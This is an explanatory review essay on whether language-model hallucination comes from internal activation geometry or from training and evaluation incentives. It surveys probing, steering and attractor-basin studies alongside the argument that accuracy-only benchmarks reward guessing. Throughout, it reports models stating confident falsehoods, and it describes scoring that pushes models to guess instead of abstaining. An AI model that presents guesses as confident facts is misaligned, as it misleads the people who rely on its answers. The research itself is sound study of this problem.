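# Is hallucination in language models a matter of internal geometry or of training incentives?

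## What hallucination is and what the two explanations claim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

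All three are wrong, and Claude's doesn't fit the initials. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool. Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Building pangenome graphs* to represent the variation among many genomes. Any of the chatbots could have replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the abbreviation.

Two lines of research try to explain answers like these. One searches the numbers a model computes while processing a question for patterns that accompany invented answers. The other argues that the ways developers train and grade models both favour guessing over admitting ignorance. To compare them, we need to know which errors each is about, and the literature is inconsistent on this.

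### The kinds of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short account of the same research for general readers, uses nearly the same words. Many papers use the term more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 reported having done so in their own work. The distinction matters because readers can tell that an answer beginning "I'm not sure, but maybe" might be wrong, while a hallucination gives them no such warning.

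Confabulation is the kind of hallucination in which a model makes up an answer when it lacks the information to give a correct one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual definition, which requires the answer to be both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed that fixes the program's chance choices. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib with identical instructions each time, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

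Kim and colleagues draw the line differently, reserving "confabulation" for errors that persist through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.) By this test the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, since another run of the same question gets it right. Two papers that report on "confabulation" may therefore have measured different things. The test also gives a modest meaning to the word "know", which is hard to define when applied to a program: a model has access to a fact if some equivalent wording of the question elicits it.

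A learned misconception is a falsehood the model has picked up from people. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a leading model of the time, answered that you may develop arthritis. The model has plenty of material on the subject, but the material is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate human text better also imitate human mistakes better.

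Some researchers would not call this hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge an answer against the training data and the text in front of the model, and treat its truth about the world as a separate matter, factuality. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but, on their view, not a hallucination. The knuckle answer would not count either, for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues define hallucination by falsehood, so they would count it.

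"Hallucination" can also mean unfaithfulness to a supplied text. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When the user asks where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. This sense of the word is older than chatbots and comes from work on summaries and translations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) sorts these errors into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which cannot be confirmed from the source. The Paris answer isn't a hallucination if hallucinations have to be false, but a good part of the literature counts it as one.

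The dispute between geometry and incentives is mainly about confabulation. Proponents of the incentive explanation use unlisted birthdays and obscure abbreviations as examples. On the geometric side, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a purpose-built set of 784 questions about the same kind of failure. A typical question is who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, confidently names somebody else. Lin and colleagues also blamed the training objective for misconceptions, arguing that it rewards a false answer whenever people have written it often enough.

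### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites it using the lists of earlier tokens. These lists are called activations or hidden states. The model uses the last layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each list and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Kazei takes readings after the model has processed the whole question and before it has produced any of the answer.

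If each list had only two numbers, every question would be a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose we ask the model a few hundred questions and colour each dot red if the model goes on to invent an answer and blue if it goes on to answer "I don't know". If the red dots gather at the lower left and the blue ones at the upper right, a straight line will separate most of them. This might be the line on which the two numbers add up to 5. A question at (1, 2) adds up to 3 and falls on the red side, while one at (4, 3) adds up to 7 and falls on the blue side. A linear probe is such a line. Fitting the probe means choosing where to put the line, and testing it means counting how many new dots, not used in the fitting, fall on the side of their own colour.

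With 2,048 numbers instead of two, the line becomes a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, but the probe still multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. In so many dimensions, a few hundred dots can nearly always be split perfectly by chance, so Kazei compresses each list to 16 numbers before fitting and scores the probe only on questions that were not used to fit it.

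Even a probe that passes this test may be detecting only a feature of the question. If most of the questions that lead to "I don't know" mention a recent year, the activations will reflect the year, and the probe may pick up only that. Kazei therefore compares each probe with prompt-feature baselines, which are classifiers that use the text of the question but not the activations. The important measure is how much the probe outperforms these baselines. Even a large margin doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

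Steering is one way to find out. The experimenter adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations partway through a run, then lets the model continue. On the graph paper, adding (2, 2) to the red dot at (1, 2) moves it to (3, 4), across the line. If the model now answers "I don't know" where it would have invented something, the addition changed its behaviour. Reading the activations alone could not have shown that effect.

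### Pretraining, abstention and calibration

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The statements in that text aren't labeled as true or false. The later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

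Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Kazei and several others call it refusal, which is a little unfortunate because the same word also describes a model declining a harmful request that it could fulfil.

Calibration means that stated or implied probabilities match actual frequencies. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without being well informed. One who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and forecasts 30% every morning, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

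### The geometric view

The view that hallucination is a matter of internal geometry bundles together three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The reading claim: activations carry a readable sign that an error is coming.
2. The steering claim: changing the activations changes whether the error occurs.
3. The shape claim: the layout of the activation space, with its regions and the paths through it, is itself what causes the error.

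One can accept the reading claim without accepting the steering claim, because an internal signal may predict hallucination even if changing that signal has no effect on it. One can also accept the steering claim without concluding that hallucination originates in the model's internal geometry. Changing the geometry may reduce hallucination even if something else caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

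The reading claim has the most adherents. Kazei traces it through Azaria and Mitchell (2023), Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Orgad and colleagues (2024), who all fitted probes to predict whether an answer would be right. Kazei defends a version of it for small models, about whether the model is about to abstain or confabulate, and also defends the steering claim for small models. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had earlier supported the steering claim by finding that features marking a familiar name suppress "I don't know" answers in Google's Gemma 2, and Lindsey and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

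Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show how someone can accept the steering claim without the shape claim. They edit a model's final activations to strengthen the correct answer's first token. In most of the models they studied, this makes the model select that token in the majority of failed cases. They add that such edits do not by themselves identify the upstream cause of the error.

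Two other groups go further. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that learned facts form attractor basins among the activations. A basin is like a hollow where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls to the same bottom. A question about a learned fact sends the activations into the basin for that fact. If the model never learned the fact, there is no basin, so the activations drift, but the model still produces a confident answer.

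Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, also argue that hallucination depends on basins, but theirs surround a default state, which they estimate by giving the model prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello". If the activations for a real question come too close to that state, later layers pull them closer still and the details of the question are lost. Both groups therefore attribute hallucination to internal geometry, but Liang and colleagues attribute it to the absence of a basin, while Cherukuri and Varshney attribute it to activations being drawn into one. Cherukuri and Varshney also make the steering claim, reporting that pushing activations towards such a basin makes hallucination more likely.

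### The incentive view

The view that training incentives are to blame consists of two claims, about successive stages in the making of a model.

1. The pretraining claim: learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable, unless the model abstains.
2. The scoring claim: tests and rewards that favour an answer over "I don't know" then keep the guessing alive.

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make both claims. The pretraining claim is meant to apply even when every sentence in the data is true, so it differs from the common complaint that models repeat errors in their data. OpenAI explains it with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs because the two differ in regular ways. If the labels are the animals' birthdays instead, no program will do well on new photographs, because there is no pattern to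 learn. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern from which to predict a stranger's date of birth. Kalai and colleagues support the comparison with theorems that relate the error rate after pretraining to the share of facts that occur only once in the data.

The pretraining claim that hallucination is unavoidable applies only to models that have learned to match the statistics of their data, as pretraining pushes them to do. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and OpenAI explicitly rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

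The scoring claim is meant to explain why post-training doesn't teach the model to abstain. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and abstaining has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. OpenAI grants that tests do not cause hallucinations directly. They influence developers, who choose data, methods and finished models with the scores in mind. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead links confabulation to training objectives that reward fluent answers over calibrated abstention. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended outcome of how people train and evaluate language models, not a deficiency inherent in the models.

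## What can be read about a coming error from a model's activations

Several groups have tested whether errors can be read from a model's activations by training probes to separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. The probes do much better than chance, but establishing what they detect is harder. Models make fewer mistakes about famous people than about obscure ones, so a probe that had only learned to recognise famous names would predict errors fairly well without detecting anything about the answer.

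### The first probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false statements by replacing a value in a true one with a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the activations, and trained a small neural network to classify the statement as true or false from them. To keep this classifier from relying on facts about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

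A classifier using activations from the best layer of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, had an average accuracy of 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a sentence) from BERT, a smaller and older language model. So OPT's activations contained some information about truth that the classifier couldn't get from BERT's embeddings.

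A model can write a statement that its own activations mark as false. Azaria and Mitchell's explanation is that a model writes one token at a time and can't take any back. When they gave GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Pluto is actually one of the two largest dwarf planets, but the opening words left few true ways to finish the sentence.

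Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, a result cited in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). A probe would fail this way if it detected only that two words belong together. It would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" goes with "France".

Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple statements, along with their negations, and ran them through the LLaMA-2 models, which have from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When they plotted the activations of the two larger models in two dimensions, the true and false statements of each type fell into separate groups. But the direction of separation wasn't always the same. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" statements separated in the opposite direction to "x is smaller than y" statements,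 so a probe trained on one set would label true statements in the other as false, and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets separated in the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more generally, whereas smaller ones may represent something closer to word association. They also report that probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and that altering the activations made a model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

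In both studies the statements came mostly from the researchers, whereas Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models had written freely. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense puzzles and film reviews. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

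Orgad and colleagues found that errors are easiest to detect from the activations at the words that give the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe on one of the Mistral models scored 0.85 at those words and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer. The best detector that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.75.

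Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset did little better on another than the output-probability detector, unless both datasets called for similar skills, such as answering factual questions. The probes usually scored above 0.5 on the new dataset, and earlier researchers had taken such scores as evidence of a universal truth direction. Orgad and colleagues conclude instead that models encode truth in several skill-specific ways.

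They also had each model answer every TriviaQA question thirty times and sorted the questions by the spread of answers. A probe could pick out the questions that drew more than ten different answers, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 depending on the model. It did much worse at picking out the questions that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time, scoring between 0.59 and 0.67. A mistake that a model makes consistently seems to be harder to detect from its activations than uncertainty about what to answer.

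### Kazei's questions and baselines

Kazei's study is a single-author preprint on models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. It is still worth a close look because it measures how much a probe improves on predicting errors from the question alone.

The question set, ConfabQA, covers science, history, culture and cinema. Of its 784 questions, 143 are about well-known facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff (when its training data ends), 153 are about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 are about later events. Test sets of this type often contain only easy questions from before the cutoff and questions about later events. The model then gets nearly all the earlier questions right and nearly all the later ones wrong, so a probe could score well by detecting only the date.

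This problem is serious for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which answered 81% of the pre-cutoff questions correctly and 0.2% of the later ones. Someone who predicted "right" for every pre-cutoff question and "wrong" for every later one would be correct about 93% of the time without looking inside the model.

The obscure questions are meant to break this link. Their answers were probably in the training data, yet Qwen3-1.7B got two thirds of them wrong. A probe therefore can't use the cutoff to tell right answers from wrong ones among the pre-cutoff questions.

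Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including its own, as correct, wrong or an abstention. It graded 235 of its own answers as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as abstentions. All the abstentions were on post-cutoff questions, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Kazei fitted a probe at every layer, training on four fifths of the questions and testing on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had served as a test. The best layer's average accuracy is the probe's score. The same questions went to four prompt-feature baselines:

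1. a classifier that sees which words and word pairs occur in the question;
2. one that sees simple measurements, such as the question's length, its capital letters and any year it mentions;
3. one that also sees the subject area;
4. one that also sees whether the question is labelled well-known, obscure or post-cutoff.

The margin is the probe's score minus that of the best baseline, in percentage points. Because the probe's score comes from the best of 29 sets of activations, it can slightly exceed the baseline's by chance. To measure this effect, Kazei shuffled the labels so that any margin would be due to chance. The margin over the word baseline still averaged 0.6 points, and it exceeded 1.3 points one time in twenty.

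### What the probes added

Kazei used the probes to make two predictions. The first was whether a model would abstain or confabulate on questions it fails to answer correctly. The second was whether its answer would be correct, and for this Kazei also used samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions generated from a database of facts.

| Margin over the best baseline, in points | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
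|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain or confabulate, ConfabQA | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |
| Correct or not, ConfabQA | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | +4.4 | not reported | +24.9 |
| Correct or not, TriviaQA | +9.6 | not reported | +21.3 |

On Qwen, the probe for abstention was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best baseline. The margin grew to 9.6 points when Kazei kept only the post-cutoff questions, so the probe wasn't just detecting which questions were recent. Llama's margin of 2.2 points is within the variation between test folds, but there was little room for a larger one because Llama abstained on 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer. A baseline could therefore do very well by nearly always predicting abstention. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where Llama's behaviour was more mixed, a probe for abstention beat the baselines by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

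Qwen's correctness probe scored 82.4% on ConfabQA, but the best baseline scored 80.0%, so the probe's score alone would overstate the evidence that the activations encode whether an answer is wrong. The probe beat the baseline by 3.0 points on pre-cutoff questions and did 2.5 points worse on obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. Kazei repeated the comparison on thirty random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The probe's advantage on the full question set held up, averaging 4.3 points, while the other two differences were consistent with zero.

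Llama's results on the two public datasets are much stronger, and margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained when Kazei removed abstentions. With abstentions included, the probe might only be detecting that one is coming, because they count as "not correct" and Llama abstains often (on 63% of PopQA questions, against 2% for Qwen). Size doesn't explain the difference between the models either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points.

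Kazei suspects that post-training partly determines how much one can read about a coming error from a model's activations. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Nobody has tested this suspicion by changing only a model's post-training.

Llama's correctness probe also transferred best to new datasets. Kazei trained a probe on each of the three datasets and tested it, unchanged, on the other two. On the dataset it was trained on, Llama's probe did better than always predicting the more common outcome by an average of 18.9 points, and on a new dataset by 15.2. Gemma's probe went from 13.1 points better to 7.0 points worse, and Qwen's from 8.7 points better to 1.2 points worse. This baseline is easier to beat than the one in the table,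 which is a classifier that uses the question.

The ConfabQA figures should also be read with caution, because Google's Gemini generated the questions and answers, and nobody checked the answers systematically before the experiments. A later automated audit of 400 post-cutoff questions flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous.

The results also depend on who grades the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with access to web search, regraded Qwen's answers and agreed with Qwen's grades on 87% of them. Under the new grades, the abstention probe's margin over the word baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The word baseline is easy to beat on correctness, so the 9.8-point margin makes the probe look better than it is. Still, the finding that Qwen's activations reveal a coming abstention much better than a coming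 error may be partly due to Qwen, a small model, grading its own answers.

### Pushing the model towards "I don't know"

Kazei then steered the models. For Qwen, Kazei shifted its activations along the probe's abstention direction only once, at the last token of the question. The tests used thirty questions Qwen had answered wrongly, thirty it had answered correctly and thirty on which it had abstained.

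When the added vector was about as long as the activation vector itself, 97% of the wrong answers turned into replies that opened like an abstention, but only 30% ended as one. For example, Qwen had named Luis Llosa as the director of the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. With the vector added, it began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Kazei then tried a much cruder method, leaving the activations alone and forcing the reply to begin with "As". The model abstained in 37% of cases, about the same as with steering. Forcing the reply to begin with "No" produced abstentions in 27%. Steering therefore seems to do little more than choose the first word. The probe's direction supports this, since the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "as".

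The opposite push was more effective, turning 77% of the abstentions into wrong answers while leaving at least 93% of the correct answers correct. The abstentions overwhelmingly gave way to confabulation, whereas we would expect some correct facts to emerge if Qwen had been holding them back. Pushing correct answers towards abstention made many of them open with "As", and a little over half still went on to give the right fact.

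Gemma was easier to steer. A push about six times the length of the activations turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions. Pushes no longer than the activations did this for 30% to 40% of wrong answers, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. Llama had confabulated on only twelve suitable questions, too few to conclude much from. Steering along Qwen's correctness direction also had no consistent effect. Equally strong pushes forward and backward along it each corrected 17% of the wrong answers, mostly on questions where the right answer had been a close runner-up.

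To see what makes up the abstention direction, Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Here it was 50 features out of 32,768. One of them promotes "As", and pushing along it alone changed the first word to an abstention opening on all thirty wrong questions. A search for a matching feature that marks confabulation turned up only topics and formatting, such as a feature for questions about awards. The dictionary captures only about half of the variation in these activations, so it could have missed one. Kazei's interpretation is that confabulation in Qwen is just the ordinary process of answering, carried out without the fact. (Other models appear to abstain by default, and the mechanism behind that needs separate treatment.)

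This makes Qwen's 7.4-point margin less surprising. At the last layer, the model is one step away from producing either "As" or something else, so, as Kazei notes, information about that choice has to be somewhere in the activations. The activations aren't guaranteed to represent whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

### Recall or truth?

Even a probe that predicts correct answers may be detecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reflect this recall.

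Suppose a model has no information about Brenda Johnston and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears next to "Chicago" so often in the training data that the model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Both answers are false, but in Obama's case the model has used a strong association with his name, which is also how it would produce a correct answer.

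Cheang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 fill-in prompts made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the subject's name when it chose the next word and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, such as the answer Chicago for Obama. They called the other errors unassociated, such as the answer Portland for Brenda Johnston. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

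They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe is very good at detecting unassociated errors, such as those about Brenda Johnston, but poor at detecting associated ones, such as those about Obama. Results for Mistral were similar, with probe scores of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. When Cheang and colleagues plotted the activations, the unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while the associated errors lay among the correct answers.

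Part of this resemblance follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated if they depended heavily on the subject's name, as correct answers do, so the two would be expected to look alike on that measure. They acknowledge this, and point out that the resemblance also appeared when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

Fine-tuning had the same problem. After training to abstain on 1,000 unassociated errors, LLaMA abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also began to abstain on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new associated errors.

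Most of the errors in the experiment were unassociated, so a good probe would catch most of them. But the mix changes with the subject's popularity. In roughly the least popular third of the range, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. People probably ask chatbots about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones. If so, a detector would miss more errors in use than in the laboratory.

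I think the title claim of Cheang and colleagues goes a little too far, though.

The probe's AUROC of 0.69 is poor, but popularity and answer probability did no better than chance on the same errors, so the probe was using information that those two measures lacked. That information may have been the type of fact requested, if models make more errors on some types than on others. A classifier that reads the question, like Kazei's baselines, would have helped to settle this, but Cheang and colleagues didn't include one.

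Their results also raise a doubt about Kazei's strongest finding. Popularity alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, and none of Kazei's baselines measures popularity. A classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't infer how famous a person is from the spelling of the name, but famous names appear many times in a language model's training data. Some of Llama's 24.9-point margin on PopQA could therefore come from familiarity with the subject.

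Several of the most confident errors in Kazei's data look like the Obama case. Qwen named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as the 27th president of the United States, and Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974. Roosevelt and Adenauer are both famous and did hold those offices. If Cheang and colleagues are correct, these are the kind of mistakes a probe is most likely to miss.

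### What a probe has to beat

High probe accuracy is not enough to show that a model represents its own errors. The probe should first beat a classifier given everything about the question that might predict an error, including its date, its difficulty and the popularity of its subject. The margin should also be larger than the margin obtained with shuffled labels. Abstentions should be excluded, because otherwise the probe can score well by detecting the first word of an abstention that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff".

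To show that activations reveal more than the model's output does, a probe has to predict errors better than the output probabilities do. Orgad and colleagues' probes did this when trained and tested on the same dataset, but rarely when tested on a different one. A probe for truth in general should keep its advantage on new kinds of questions without retraining, and the baselines should be tested under the same conditions.

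Errors that come from a strong but misleading association are the hardest to tell apart from correct answers. For example, a model may answer that Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. A probe that detects only missing knowledge can still be useful, since it would catch many confabulations, which are the errors the incentive explanation mainly addresses. But it would be evidence only that the activations reflect whether the model has something to recall, not whether what it recalls is correct.

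## Whether the shape of the representation space explains hallucination

The shape claim, which goes further than the reading claim, is that the layout of a model's activations causes hallucination. Finding different activations for right and wrong answers isn't enough to support the shape claim, because a model computes its output from its activations, so some difference is almost guaranteed.

The shape of the representation space could be related to hallucination in three ways. It could cause the error, in which case changing only the shape should prevent it. It could accompany the error without causing it. Or it could redescribe something we already knew, if "the model has no region for this fact" only means that the model never learned the fact.

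### How the right answer loses

An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper attributed hallucination to geometric compression rather than missing knowledge. Compression generally means squeezing distinct things into too little of the activation space, which makes them hard to tell apart. The current version, which corrects an error in the code, instead attributes wrong answers to the last step of the computation.

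The model has a fixed list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. At the last step, it scores each token by multiplying the token's list, number by number, with the final activations and adding up the products. Suppose the model is asked where Obama was born, the final activations are (2, 1), and the lists are (3, 1) for "Chicago" and (1, 3) for "Honolulu". Chicago scores 6 + 1 = 7 and Honolulu scores 2 + 3 = 5. The selection margin is the right answer's score minus that of its strongest rival. Here it is 5 − 7 = −2, so the model wrongly answers "Chicago".

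Ruscio and Thompson's edit moves the activations toward the right answer's list. Adding (1, 3) to the activations gives (3, 4), so Honolulu scores 15 and Chicago 13. Chicago's score also rises because the two lists point partly the same way, and the edit fails if they overlap too much.

Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 PopQA questions. In 23% to 43% of the failures, depending on the model and the decoding method, the right token was distinguishable from other answers of the same type in the middle layers. A control probe trained on random labels found this in only 10% to 15% of failures. So the models sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the right one was detectable inside them.

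When experimenters strengthened the right token to the level typical of the model's successes, the model chose it in 83% to 92% of failures, while random edits of the same size almost never had this effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experimenters supplied the answer. If the edit were releasing knowledge the model already had, we would also expect it to work better when the right token had been detectable beforehand, but it didn't. Only 31% to 38% of the failures ended in a fully correct answer after the edit.

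A second experiment gives better evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". They then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied activations came from a different question. The models had evidently learned these facts, and a difference in activations determined whether they used them.

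However, the search found only 18 to 45 such cases per model, compared with 358 to 426 failures. More varied rewordings might uncover others, but missing knowledge could still explain most of the failures.

A negative selection margin can't explain why a model chose the wrong token, because it is just another description of that choice. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that late-layer activations for hallucinated answers lie closer to decision boundaries, but much of this finding is also redescription. Two tokens tie at a boundary, so being near one means that another token scored almost as high as the one the model chose.

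Word frequency is a more promising candidate, but the advantage that common tokens tend to start with mostly accompanies the errors rather than causing them. The average final activations already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, yet removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of those failures.

The correction to the paper also shows how fragile these measurements are. The earlier code rescaled the final activations twice. For Qwen2.5-3B, the distorted activations reproduced the model's own top choice only 16% of the time, and strengthening the right answer seemed almost never to change that choice. In the corrected version, strengthening the right answer changes the top choice in 91% of failures, although this version also used different prompts and a different selection of questions.

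### Facts without a basin

To test their theory that hallucination is the absence of a basin, Liang and colleagues invented entities, gave each a unique code, and taught a model the codes by training small add-on sets of weights. They therefore knew exactly which facts the model had learned.

The distance from the activations to the nearest basin of a learned fact separated correct recall from hallucination much better than output entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. A detector based on distance rejected no correct answers, while one based on entropy rejected the vast majority of them. The distance also worked on ordinary factual questions without added training.

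In the main experiment, though, Liang and colleagues determined which facts had basins by choosing which facts to teach the model. A basin was missing because the model hadn't been taught the fact, and the way to create one would be to teach it. So "there is no basin" adds little to "the model never learned it" as an explanation of why the model lacks the right answer.

The theory better explains why the model sounds sure of itself. According to Liang and colleagues, the activations show whether the model has found a learned fact, but the final step that converts them into token scores loses this information and produces a confident answer either way. They also report that the fraction of confident hallucinations grows with model size, even as the overall error rate falls. If they are right, part of the problem is that the final step was trained only to predict the next word.

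The same theory also covers conflicts between a fact the model has learned and a text in the prompt. The text pulls the activations away from the correct basin, and the output entropy doesn't rise, so it gives no warning. In this case the geometry is more than another way of describing the model's ignorance, because the model did learn the fact.

### Falling into a basin

In their rival theory, Cherukuri and Varshney define the basin at each layer as all activations within some distance r of a centre. The centre is the average of the activations for about 1,000 nearly empty prompts.

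Suppose each later layer reduces the distance to the centre to at most a fraction α of its previous value. If the distance starts at r, it is at most α^k × r after k layers. For example, if r is 10 and α is 0.8, the distance is at most 3.3 after five layers. The details of the question would be lost through this shrinking.

Real layers may not shrink distances in this way. In Cherukuri and Varshney's proof, α is the product of a number below 1 from the layer's rescaling step and a number above 1 from the rest of the layer. They conclude that α can be kept below 1, but this doesn't follow. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 1.5, α is 1.35 and the distance grows.

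Their main experiments also test something different from the theory. They average the activations for correct answers and for hallucinated answers in a labelled dataset, then check which average a new example is closer to. This is a simple kind of probe, and it doesn't use the nearly empty prompts at all. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue questions | Summaries | TruthfulQA |
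|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
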